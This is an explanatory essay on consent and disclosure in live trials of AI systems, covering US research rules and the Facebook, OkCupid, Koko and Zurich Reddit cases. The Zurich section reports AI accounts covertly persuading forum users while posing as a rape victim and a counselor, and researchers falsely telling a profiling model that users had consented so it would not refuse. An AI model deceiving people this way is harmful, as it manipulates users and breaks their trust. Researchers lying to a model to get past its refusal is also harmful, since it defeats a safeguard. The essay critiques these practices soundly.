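# Telling People When AI Systems Are Tested on Their Real Cases

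## What is a live trial of an AI system, and when do research rules require consent?

A live trial of an AI system is any use of the system on real people's cases that is meant, at least partly, to find out how well it works. Hospitals run live trials on patients' scans, government agencies on benefit claims, online platforms on their users' searches and posts, and AI companies on conversations with their chatbots and on their own engineers' code. Developers usually test on old or invented cases first, but those tests leave out much of what happens in use. For example, files arrive with pages missing, and busy staff follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Anyone who wants to know whether a system works eventually has to try it on real people's cases.

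People whose cases are used in a live trial of an AI system are often not told about it. Medicine and the behavioral sciences have had rules for research on people since the middle of the twentieth century, and the core of those rules is a duty to ask for consent first. Many live trials of AI go ahead without consent, usually without breaking the rules, partly because of how the trials work and partly because of how the rules define research.

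### One claim, five designs

In an invented case, Ruth Adler, a 52-year-old warehouse worker, injures her spine and applies to her state for a disability benefit. Her file contains ninety pages of medical notes, and a caseworker must decide whether she qualifies. The state has bought an AI system that reads such files and recommends approval, refusal or a request for more evidence.

The caseworker is the system's user, who sees the screen, was trained on the system and can complain to the vendor. Adler is the affected person, the one whose case the system processes. She has never seen the system and may not know it exists. With a consumer chatbot, the user and the affected person are usually the same, so an on-screen notice reaches everyone who needs it. In Adler's case, the notice reaches only the caseworker.

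Suppose the state runs a pilot, a live trial limited in time, place or number in which staff use the system's output. For three months, caseworkers in the office handling Adler's case see a recommendation on every file. The recommendation can influence their decision, but they can overrule it. The agency's managers, the vendor and the caseworkers all know about the pilot, but Adler knows only if one of them tells her. The system could miss a surgeon's letter on page 71 and recommend refusal, and a caseworker with forty more files waiting might agree. Adler would then lose months of income. If she appealed, she would argue against the caseworker's reasoning, although the system made the original mistake.

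In an A/B test, the agency assigns each claim at random to the current version of the system or to a new one, and compares the results. Again, the output is used in the decision, but the caseworkers may not know which version they are using, and the analysts may prefer it that way. The risk for Adler is that her claim is assigned to the worse version. In *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) drew on the experience of Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, where about two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve the measures they were meant to improve. In search engines, which engineers had already tuned for years, the failure rate was 80 to 90 percent. Failing to improve a click rate is very different from harming someone, but these figures are a reason not to assume that the new version is probably better.

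In a staged rollout, the vendor uses the new version on a small share of cases and increases the share in steps. Kohavi and colleagues describe how large companies automate this, starting with a small percentage of users at a single data center. The platform computes a scorecard about every fifteen minutes and automatically stops the experiment if key measures fall below set limits. If nothing important has worsened after several hours, it moves on to a larger share. A release that bad results can still halt is a live trial, even though an agency might call it deployment and say that testing is over. Here too, the system's output reaches the decision, and if the vendor updates its software remotely, there may be nobody at the agency who knows about the trial.

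The safeguards in such a rollout suit websites better than benefit offices. The early scorecards have too little data to detect the improvement the engineers hope for, so they serve only to catch gross failures. A crash or a slow page shows up in fifteen minutes, but a wrongful refusal doesn't show up until Adler wins her appeal, perhaps a year later, and by then every office in the state may have the new version.

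In a shadow deployment, which doctors call a silent trial, the system's output plays no part in the decision. The system reads Adler's file and stores a recommendation in a database that no one deciding her claim can see. Analysts later compare the stored recommendations with what the caseworkers did. The caseworkers don't need to know about the trial. Adler's claim comes out as it would have without the system, but her medical notes have gone to one more computer system, perhaps at another company. The recommendation might also take into account the surgeon's letter that the caseworker overlooked, yet no one who could act on it would see it.

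Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model in its own work, is the hardest to picture from Adler's side. Suppose the vendor's engineers use an unreleased model to rewrite the code that splits scanned files into pages. The model recommends nothing about Adler, but the code it rewrote still affects her claim, and a fault in that code could drop a page from thousands of files at once. Or suppose an engineer asks the model to look into a bug report that has her file attached. Her medical history then enters a system that nobody outside the company has examined. Some of the vendor's employees would know about these uses, but the agency, the caseworker and Adler almost certainly would not.

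### What telling her could mean

An agency that promises Adler transparency could mean several things. The easiest to provide is public notice, a description of the trial on the agency's website or in a register. Adler will probably never read it, but a journalist, a legislator or a disability organization might, and can then ask questions that she has no means of asking.

Individual notice goes to Adler herself. A letter with her claim form explains that her office is trying out an AI system until May, that the system makes recommendations and a caseworker decides, and how to request a second look. The letter doesn't let her refuse, but if her claim fails she knows what to challenge. An opt-out lets her refuse, though she stays in the trial unless she does. It is useful only if leaving puts her at no disadvantage. If claims handled without the AI system take six weeks longer, few people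 living on their savings will opt out.

Informed consent reverses the default, so Adler's claim stays out of the trial until she has had an adequate explanation and freely agreed. With debriefing, the agency tells her after the trial that her claim was included and what it did with the claim. That is too late for her to refuse, though perhaps in time for an appeal. Debriefing may also influence the agency beforehand, since officials who know they will have to write to every claimant have a reason to design a trial they can defend.

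An agency can do any of this for its caseworkers without doing it for the claimants. Staff who sign a form letting researchers record their clicks have consented to a study of themselves, but they cannot consent for Adler.

### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

The modern rules began with the criminal trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The standards drawn up to judge them became *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947. Its first sentence makes the voluntary consent of the subject "absolutely essential." The experimenter must explain the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods and foreseeable hazards, and cannot delegate the duty of checking the consent. The subject may end the experiment if continuing comes to seem impossible. The Code has no exceptions, so read literally, it would forbid an A/B test on Adler's claim without her agreement, along with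 much harmless research.

The United States took a more flexible approach. In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to identify the principles behind ethical research, and in 1979 the commission published *The Belmont Report*, which sets out three. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own choices and protecting those who are less able to. This principle leads to the requirement of informed consent, which the commission divides into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research. The commission asked whether researchers were choosing some groups, such as welfare patients, because they were easy to reach or in a weak position rather than because of their connection to the problem under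 study. Disability claimants come close to that description because the agency already holds their files and they have nowhere else to apply.

The commission also considered studies that full disclosure would ruin. Researchers may withhold information if this is truly necessary to the study's goals, if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and if there is an adequate plan to debrief the subjects where appropriate. They must still answer direct questions truthfully. They should also distinguish cases where disclosure would invalidate the research from cases where it would only inconvenience the investigator. Many people who argue for silent AI trials should make the same distinction.

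The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, however, reached no view on trials like the one in Adler's office. It explained in a footnote that social experimentation may raise substantially different problems from biomedical and behavioral research, and it left the matter to a successor body.

The binding American rules are the Common Rule, a regulation whose core text is shared by many federal departments. It was first published in 1991 and underwent a major revision in 2017, with which researchers had to comply from January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The revised version was still in force in June 2026, according to *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. For research within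 its scope, the rule requires review by an ethics board, which American law calls an institutional review board, and informed consent unless the board waives it.

Whether the rules cover a trial then depends almost entirely on the definitions in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Research is a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge." A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction and uses it, or obtains, uses, studies or generates identifiable private information. Changing someone's environment for a study counts as an intervention.

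In a study of the pilot or the A/B test on Adler's claim, both she and the caseworker are human subjects, because the researchers have changed the caseworker's screen to see what happens and are using Adler's medical file. Even shadow deployment seems to fall within the definition, because the system uses identifiable private information about her and generates more of it. Under the rule, a trial involves human subjects if someone is doing research on identifiable people, even if the system's output is never used in their cases.

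When the rule requires consent, researchers must begin their explanation with a short statement of the key information a person would need to decide whether to take part. They must make clear that the study is research and describe its purpose, duration and procedures, the foreseeable risks and benefits, and any alternatives that might be better for the person. They must also name someone to contact and state that refusing carries no penalty and no loss of benefits to which the person is otherwise entitled, an assurance that would matter more to Adler than the rest of the form.

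### Minimal risk and the waiver of consent

An ethics board can waive consent, which allows a study to run without asking each participant. The general waiver in the HHS text has five conditions. The research must involve no more than minimal risk. It must be research that could not practicably be done without the waiver. If it uses identifiable information, it must be research that could not practicably be done with that information in a non-identifiable form. The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Whenever appropriate, the researchers must give the subjects additional relevant information afterwards, which amounts to a qualified duty to debrief.

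Research is minimal risk if the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This standard is hard to apply to benefit claims. Losing a year's income by mistake is not a routine discomfort, but anyone who applies for a disability benefit already runs the risk that a caseworker will get it wrong. It helps somewhat that boards must count only the risks that the research itself adds. Shadow deployment adds almost no risk apart from the risk to privacy. The risk added by the pilot is the difference between the error rate with the system and the error rate without it, which the pilot is supposed to measure. A board that accepts "minimal risk" for an untested recommender is therefore relying on a prediction of that difference.

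The practicability condition is also harder to meet than waiver applicants may hope. The agency already writes to every claimant, so it can hardly claim that it has no way to reach them. It might argue more plausibly that claimants who agree would differ from those who refuse, which would weaken the comparison, but the facts of the particular trial would have to support this. Adler has an interest in knowing the real grounds for a refusal, and a waiver that kept her from learning them would be hard to reconcile with the fourth condition, which protects rights and welfare. On a careful reading, then, shadow deployment should get a waiver without much trouble, but a pilot that influences decisions should not, unless the agency has good evidence from earlier testing and a second reader for every refusal.

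The rule makes it much easier to waive consent in studies of public benefits. If state or local officials conduct or approve a study of a benefit program, or of the procedures for obtaining benefits, a board may waive consent if it also finds that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver. Adler's pilot is just the sort of study this provision describes. The conditions about minimal risk, debriefing, and subjects' rights and welfare do not apply to this waiver. The board must still approve the study as a whole, which includes finding that its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits and that the selection of subjects is fair.

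A study of a public benefit program is exempt from the Common Rule if a federal department conducts or supports the study and first enters it on a public list. The exemption removes the rule's requirements for both ethics review and consent.

These provisions are partly defensible because governments often change benefit procedures without asking each recipient, and requiring consent only when a change is carefully studied would discourage such studies. It is still odd that welfare recipients, whom the Belmont commission specifically named as a group it worried about, can have fewer protections in a study under the rule that grew out of its principles than a student who fills in a questionnaire for a psychology department.

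A second set of rules, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers drugs and medical devices, including some AI software. FDA's consent requirements apply because of the product being studied, so they can bind a private company that takes no federal research money. They were long stricter than the Common Rule, requiring consent except in certain life-threatening situations, in emergency research, or under a presidential waiver for some military operations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 allowed an exception for minimal-risk studies. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) added the exception to the regulations, effective January 22, 2024, with five conditions that match those of the Common Rule's general waiver.

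A hospital that tests an AI stroke detector in a silent trial can ask its ethics board to waive consent under either set of rules. If the detector's alerts decide which patient a doctor sees first, it is much harder to argue that the trial poses minimal risk. The FDA's rules have no equivalent of the easy path for benefit programs, but this doesn't help Adler, because software that sorts benefit claims is not a medical product.

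### How a trial stays outside the rules

HHS has published guidance on quality improvement, the routine work by which hospitals measure and improve their own care. It gives four questions to ask in order, and a live trial can fall outside the research rules at any of them. Does the activity involve research? Does the research involve human subjects? Does it qualify for an exemption? If not, does HHS conduct or support it, or is it covered by an assurance, which is an institution's written promise to the government to follow the rules? The guidance predates the revised rule and is not binding, but HHS says it still reflects the department's general thinking.

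Most of the argument is about the first. According to the department, a hospital that introduces a practice and collects data for clinical or administrative purposes is not doing research, and needs neither ethics review nor consent. Ohio State University's *Research vs Quality Assurance/Improvement* likewise treats work designed solely for internal purposes as usually outside the rules, and the University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* allows the same reasoning in education and community settings as well as health care. A benefits agency could easily make the same argument by saying that its pilot is meant only to improve claims handling in its own offices.

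The department's examples, however, are a poor match for AI trials. One is a hospital group that adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks whether errors fall. Another is a clinic that starts using a widely accepted test of patients' mental capacity. Both practices are already known to work, and the data only show whether staff are applying them properly. But under the guidance, a project that introduces an untested clinical intervention partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works may be research, even if it also improves care. Whether the team plans to publish does not determine whether the project is research.

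The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, sets a clearer test for its own staff. Under NIH's *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), a project is research if it raises the risk to participants, randomizes them into groups to make the comparison more reliable, tests something beyond current science and experience, uses nonstandard practices, or is designed to compare patients, providers or hospitals that get an intervention with others that do not. By that standard, the A/B test on Adler's claim is research, and so is the pilot if it is meant to compare her office with neighboring ones. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* also lists randomization as a sign of research, along with a fixed protocol and funding from organizations with a commercial interest in the results.

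Others doubt that randomizing people should matter so much. Kohavi and colleagues suggest that evaluating minor changes to usual care may be closer to quality improvement, and that randomization alone need not make it research. They point to NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system that completed ten randomized tests within a year, each on hundreds or thousands of patients. Its staff learned, for example, that their appointment-reminder letters had no effect. It is hard to see how signed consent forms would have protected those patients. Randomization is good evidence that someone wants to learn something general, but it doesn't show that a trial is dangerous. Randomizing people between two reminder letters is harmless, while giving an untested recommender to every claimant in the state may do a lot of damage even without randomization.

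That points to the main weakness of the first question, which depends on what the organizers designed the work to produce. Two trials can expose Adler to the same chance of a wrongful refusal, but the rule treats them differently if only one is designed to produce knowledge that is useful elsewhere. Product development can fall outside the rule for the same reason. The rule's definition of research includes testing and evaluation, so a company can't avoid the rule just by calling its experiment a test. But it can argue, often truthfully, that it only wanted to know whether version B of its own product beats version A and wasn't seeking general knowledge.

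On the second question, a trial falls outside the rule if the investigators cannot readily tell who the people are and did not collect the data by dealing with them for the study. Removing the names from old claim files before the system reads them may be enough. The Congressional Research Service reports that commentators warn AI makes supposedly anonymous records easier to trace back to people, which would weaken the rule's assumptions. The same report leaves open, as a question for Congress, whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable information is used to develop AI applications.

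The third question removes the federal benefit studies described above. It also removes many analyses of health records already covered by the federal medical privacy rule, and a hospital's silent trial may well be one of these. The privacy rule separately requires patients to authorize the research, but a board can waive that requirement too.

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for experiments on its own product is ordinarily outside it, regardless of the experiment's size or purpose. Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research* describes an earlier proposal to extend the rules to every study at an institution that receives government funding, even if a drug company paid for the study. The current rule is narrower. Even the proposal would not have covered technology firms without government funding,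 and those firms experiment on a scale that no ethics board has handled. In 2020 Kohavi and colleagues reported that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft ran more than 20,000 controlled experiments a year, and that a single visitor to Bing, Google or LinkedIn took part in tens of them at once.

Every row of the table describes the same A/B test, in which a coin toss decides which of two versions is used on Adler's claim. The rows differ only in who runs the test, except that in the third row her benefit is a federal one.

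| Who runs the test | Status under the Common Rule | What the rule gives Adler |
|---|---|---|
| A university team with a federal research grant and the state's approval | Covered research | Ethics board review, and consent unless the board waives it, which the benefit-program provision makes easy |
| The state agency, with its own money, to choose a version for its offices | Arguably quality improvement, and without federal support probably not covered in any case | Nothing |
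| A federal department studying its own benefit program | Exempt | An entry on a public list before the test starts |
| The vendor, with its own money, to improve its product | Not covered | Nothing |

The vendor may still face other limits. The Common Rule leaves stricter state laws in place, other legislation such as the European Union's AI Act has its own requirements, and some companies run internal reviews. But the professor, unlike the vendor, has a duty to get Adler's consent first, which the Nuremberg judges thought essential to any experiment on a human being.

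The vendor and the professor can also divide the work. The vendor runs the test as ordinary business, then gives the professor the results with the names removed. Under the HHS guidance, an analysis involves no human subjects if the investigators cannot readily identify anyone from the data and did not gather it by dealing with people for the study. The professor can then publish a paper on what happened to Adler and thousands of other claimants, even though no ethics board looked at the experiment before it ran. Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions, which became public in 2014, divided the work in much the same way.

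## What happened when people learned of secret experiments?

For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some emotional posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether they would then write happier or sadder posts. Its users found out in June 2014, which angered people, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Experiments by a dating site, a mental health service and a university later provoked similar anger. The four experiments hid different things from different people, so comparing them helps to show what people objected to.

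### Facebook's news feeds

The researchers wanted to know whether emotions spread through written posts alone. Facebook's software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Each time users in one group opened their feed, it omitted each positive post with a probability between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the user. A second group lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random. Omitted posts stayed on their author's page, and private messages arrived as usual. But a friend's news of a death in the family would probably have counted as negative, and the experiment could keep it out of the feed.

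The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. Cutting negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest shift was about one-fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is detectable only with a huge sample.

Numbers this small are fairly good evidence against the charge that Facebook made its users miserable. But Kramer and colleagues counted words in status updates and did not measure anyone's health, so their average can't show whether a few people were badly hurt. Fortune (2014) quoted the privacy activist Lauren Weinstein, who wondered whether the company had killed anyone, given its scale and the number of depressed people using it.

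According to the paper's one sentence on consent, the work fitted Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which every user agrees before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research." Two of the three authors had been at Cornell University, whose ethics board decided that the project lay outside its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research, although only Kramer, who worked at Facebook, ran the experiment and analyzed the data. If designing an experiment doesn't count as taking part in it, university researchers can plan almost any study and have a company carry it out without their ethics board's review.

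Inder Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, responded in July with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). Verma wrote that PNAS expects its authors to follow the Common Rule, but that the rule did not apply to Facebook or prevent the academics from using its data. Verma still found it "a matter of concern" that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opt-out. The journal did not retract the paper. In *Unexpected expectations*, a study of the public reaction, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) report that one of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails and that both Facebook and the lead author apologized. The backlash had surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

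### OkCupid's false match scores

Christian Rudder, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, responded to the outcry over Facebook in late July 2014 with a blog post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!* He wrote that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time, and described three of OkCupid's own. In January 2013, the site removed all photographs for seven hours, a change that was obvious to users. Another test hid the text of some profiles, and a third involved lying to people.

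OkCupid gives each pair of users a "match percentage." Rudder wanted to know whether a high score predicted good conversations or caused them, since people who believe they are compatible may try harder. The site therefore displayed a 90 percent match to pairs whose true score was 30 percent, and told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. People who saw a falsely high score sent more first messages and were more likely to go on to exchange four messages, which OkCupid treated as the start of a real conversation. When the test ended, OkCupid sent the users their correct scores, a partial debriefing that came too late for anyone who had already ignored a good match.

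Many of the readers who commented under the post were delighted, and two asked for the data or a job. One saw only honest curiosity in the tests, unlike Facebook's, and promised to object if OkCupid ever began pairing people who were wrong for each other, although the third test had done roughly that. Another hoped the company had not deprived him of a relationship. A third pointed out that nobody could now know whether a score was real. But fans of a company's blog are not a representative sample of its customers. In *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea*, Dalton (2014) described continuing outrage among online daters, many of whom felt like lab rats, and said the company remained unapologetic.

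### Koko's co-written messages

Koko is an online service on which people in distress exchange messages with anonymous volunteers. On January 6, 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people using GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. For a few days in October 2022, volunteers could have the model draft a reply, which they then edited, sent or discarded. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) reports Morris's findings that the feature was used in more than 30,000 messages, that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved. But Morris also said the approach had failed "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine."

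Most readers took this to mean that Koko had passed off machine-written sympathy as human and told the users later. Morris replied that they had misunderstood. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he said the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team. According to NowThis' *When AI Meets Mental Health ... Where is the Line?* (2023), he had meant the volunteers. These explanations differ slightly, but Morris consistently said that every AI-assisted message had carried a label from the start and that Koko had introduced users to its bot when they joined. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), a report based on an NBC News interview with Morris, quotes the message recipients saw: "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)."

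If Morris is right, the early accounts of a wholly hidden AI were wrong, and Koko told its users more than Facebook or OkCupid had. Even so, the label "in collaboration with Koko Bot" was poor notice, because Koko Bot already ran the whole service. When Vice's reporters tried it, the bot asked them what was wrong, passed their problem to a stranger, and offered them four ready-made openings for a reply to someone else, such as "I've been there." A regular user could easily have thought the label referred to these usual functions. Koko also promised on the chat platform Discord to connect people with "real people who truly get you."

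Recipients could learn from the label that a bot had some part in the message, but not that a trial was taking place, that a new language model might have written every word, or that Koko was comparing their ratings. Morris described the feature as "opt-in," which was true for the volunteers, who decided whether to use it, but the person waiting for help could only choose to leave the reply unread. As with the caseworker and Ruth Adler, only the user of the system had agreed, not the person affected.

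Morris also argued that the experiment was exempt from informed consent because Koko collected no identifying information and did not plan to publish a study. The plan not to publish is a weak reason, because he had announced the findings in a thread that got more than eight million views. His stronger argument was that Koko had received no federal funding. If so, the Common Rule would probably not apply anyway.

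The critics objected mainly because of who the users were. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that people seeking such support are vulnerable and that anyone using untested technology on them should "overly disclose." According to a report collected in the AI Incident Database, Koko says most of the two million people who have used its support are adolescents. These critics cited a risk of harm rather than a known injury, and Morris said Koko had monitored the replies and always directed people at higher risk to crisis lines. Koko had already withdrawn the feature by the time of the outcry because the messages felt sterile. Morris then said the company was looking for a way to have an outside ethics board review changes to its product.

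### The Zurich accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. People who change their minds award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the forum without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

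*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, says the researchers assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, language models saw only the post. For the second, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last hundred posts and comments. For the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote sixteen candidate replies, an AI judge chose one, and the account posted it after at least ten minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

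These comments won deltas 17, 18 and 9 percent of the time respectively, compared with 3 percent for human ones. The figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because the team discarded every post that later disappeared from the forum. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The draft does not mention these identities. A reader who was persuaded by a supposed survivor may have been responding to the testimony rather than the argument, so the experiment cannot show how persuasive an AI would be if it told the truth.

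The researchers disclosed the experiment to the moderators, who told the forum in late April 2025. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team maintained "an unaware setting was necessary." Earlier studies had used paid volunteers in artificial conditions. The researchers argued that people who have agreed to take part cannot show how users behave when they don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them, as would be the case with real manipulators.

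This argument would be strong on most of the internet, but it doesn't fit r/ChangeMyView, where people post to hear attempts at persuasion. The researchers had even called the setting ethical because users ask for opposing arguments. But the users didn't know that a machine was writing to them and sometimes inventing a life story. The team could have asked the moderators whether members might agree in advance to see some unmarked AI comments over the following months. The moderators had helped with other studies but said they would have refused this one. A likely refusal doesn't justify failing to ask, though it is a reason to look for another forum or another design.

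Later research also weakens the claim that only planted accounts could answer the question. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set up their own conversations with 6,923 people and found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the covert manipulation that worried the Zurich team. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36. These results don't contradict the Zurich team's, because that team hid the use of a chatbot rather than the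 attempt to persuade. But researchers can study stealth by inviting people to join a study, concealing its exact aim and explaining it afterwards, which the Belmont commission allowed under conditions.

According to the Zurich draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had found the project "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the team did not follow it on any point that users could have noticed. 404 Media also found that the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, presumably so that the model would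 not refuse the work.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to stop publication. The university first replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing such important insights would be disproportionate. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised to investigate and to adopt a stricter review process, in which its committee would consult online communities before experiments on them.

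### What people objected to

Outright lying does not explain the anger very well. OkCupid showed people false match scores and did not apologize, while Facebook apologized even though it had told users nothing false and had altered a feed that it already filtered and constantly adjusted. One difference is that a wrong match score may waste an evening, but Facebook was deliberately trying to change people's moods. Its users could not check afterwards whether a bad week had been part of the experiment.

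The lies themselves were central to the complaint about the Zurich accounts. Members were using a forum that banned undisclosed AI, and some had replied to an account they believed was a rape victim's. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* calls this worse than Facebook's study because the manipulation was more personal and more political, and it broke the platform's policy.

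There is little evidence of harm to individuals in any of the four cases. The clearest damage was to the r/ChangeMyView forum itself. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people there would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch replied that this trust had been misplaced to begin with. It may have been, but Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of the team's first 34 accounts within two weeks. The company was apparently at least trying to keep bots out, and the researchers made that harder.

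Users' vulnerability mattered most in the Koko case, where it explains much of why people reacted so strongly even though the trial was labeled on screen. Someone looking for help at a bad moment is less likely to read a notification carefully and less free to turn down the reply.

In all four cases, people complained that nobody had asked for their consent. *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the digital social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives two main reasons for the outrage at Facebook: users had consented to nothing beyond the standard terms of service, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. People can object to not being asked even if they accept that a trial was safe. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that taking part in a study is a service to the researchers, so people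 are entitled to know about the risks even when those are low.

All four experiments also came to light because the people who ran them chose to reveal them. KevinMD (2014), a medical blog, noted during the Facebook affair that a company that publishes an experiment on a general question attracts scrutiny, while one that experiments to increase its profits and keeps the findings to itself does not, although the second kind probably carries more risk and less benefit for everyone else. Morris told Gizmodo that he shouldn't have discussed the test on Twitter. The Reddit moderators instead feared that publishing the Zurich results would encourage other researchers to run secret experiments. That worry is reasonable for academics who want publications, but much less so for companies, which can profit from a secret test without publishing anything. The greater danger with companies is that public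 anger will lead them to keep their experiments secret.

### Is accepting the terms of service consent?

Even after apologizing, Facebook maintained that people should have known from its terms of service that such experiments were possible. Morris made a similar argument for Koko, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*. The argument is partly right. Nobody has to join a social network, websites change constantly, and a site that asked permission before testing each new button would be unbearable to use. For trivial tests, a general warning in the terms may be all users want.

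But the argument goes much further by equating acceptance of the policy with informed consent. Facebook's policy falls short on all three of the Belmont commission's elements of consent: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Skepchick (2014) quoted the relevant line as it stood when the study became public: the company could use data for "internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement." This describes what Facebook may do with users' information, but doesn't suggest that Facebook might change what they see to alter their feelings. Even a very careful reader would have agreed to have their posts analyzed without knowing about the experiment.

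Most people don't read such policies carefully, and companies know it, so a click on "I agree" is weak evidence that anyone understood. The consent was also hard to call voluntary, since the only way to refuse was to give up Facebook, along with the friends and photographs on it. Even that option was of little use in January 2012, because users who didn't know about the experiment had no reason to leave that week in particular. The Nuremberg Code requires that subjects be free to end an experiment, but people can't use that freedom if they don't know the experiment has begun.

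The Zurich case raises another problem for the argument, because Reddit's users had also accepted terms, and those terms and the forum's rules prohibited what the researchers did. If people are bound by the terms they accept, they are surely entitled to rely on them too. Koko's users could make a similar point about its promise of real people. Companies that cite terms permitting an experiment rarely mention the other assurances that brought people to the service.

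The argument also applies only to people who have accepted terms. When the vendor tests its software on Adler's disability claim, its contract is with the state, and the only person who might click "I agree" is the caseworker.

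## Is it inconsistent to object to a test but accept a rollout?

Facebook and OkCupid routinely changed their services without asking users, who were outraged only when they learned that some of the changes were experiments. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks this reaction comes from a mistake in moral reasoning, which she named the "A/B illusion" in a law review article, *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). People under the illusion see risk and abuse of power in an experiment, but not in a powerful person's decision to impose the same untested idea on everyone. If Meyer is right, some of the demand to know about live trials comes only from prejudice against the word "experiment."

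### Meyer's argument

Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, describes a chief executive whose employees save too little for retirement. The executive suspects they would save more if the company's yearly letter told them how much colleagues their age save. She could keep the old letter or send everybody the new one on a hunch, and nobody would expect her to ask permission for either. But if she sends everybody the new letter, she won't know whether it worked, because savings also rise and fall for other reasons. If she sends it to a random half of the staff, she can find out. Meyer can't see why this third choice should cause outrage when the first two do not.

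In slides for a talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Meyer set out the general argument in steps, which come to this:

1. It would be acceptable to give A to everyone in a group, and equally acceptable to give B to everyone.
2. Neither A nor B is known to be better, and the people concerned don't prefer one to the other.
3. It is acceptable to treat people unequally for a while.
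4. Therefore, assigning people to A or B at random gives nobody an unacceptable treatment, and it has the advantage of showing what A and B do.

The conclusion follows because everyone in the test gets either A or B. The test is done without consent, but a rollout of A or B would be too. An objector has to reject a premise or show that a test does something to people besides giving them A or B.

One of Meyer's real examples is the education company Pearson, which gave students at different schools one of three versions of its software, two with encouraging messages and one without. When the test became public in 2018, one internet commenter compared the researchers to Nazis. Yet nobody had complained about the old software, which offered no encouragement, and probably nobody would have complained if Pearson had added messages for everyone. Adding them would have been a mistake, because students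 without messages attempted 212 problems, against 156 and 174 in the two groups with messages.

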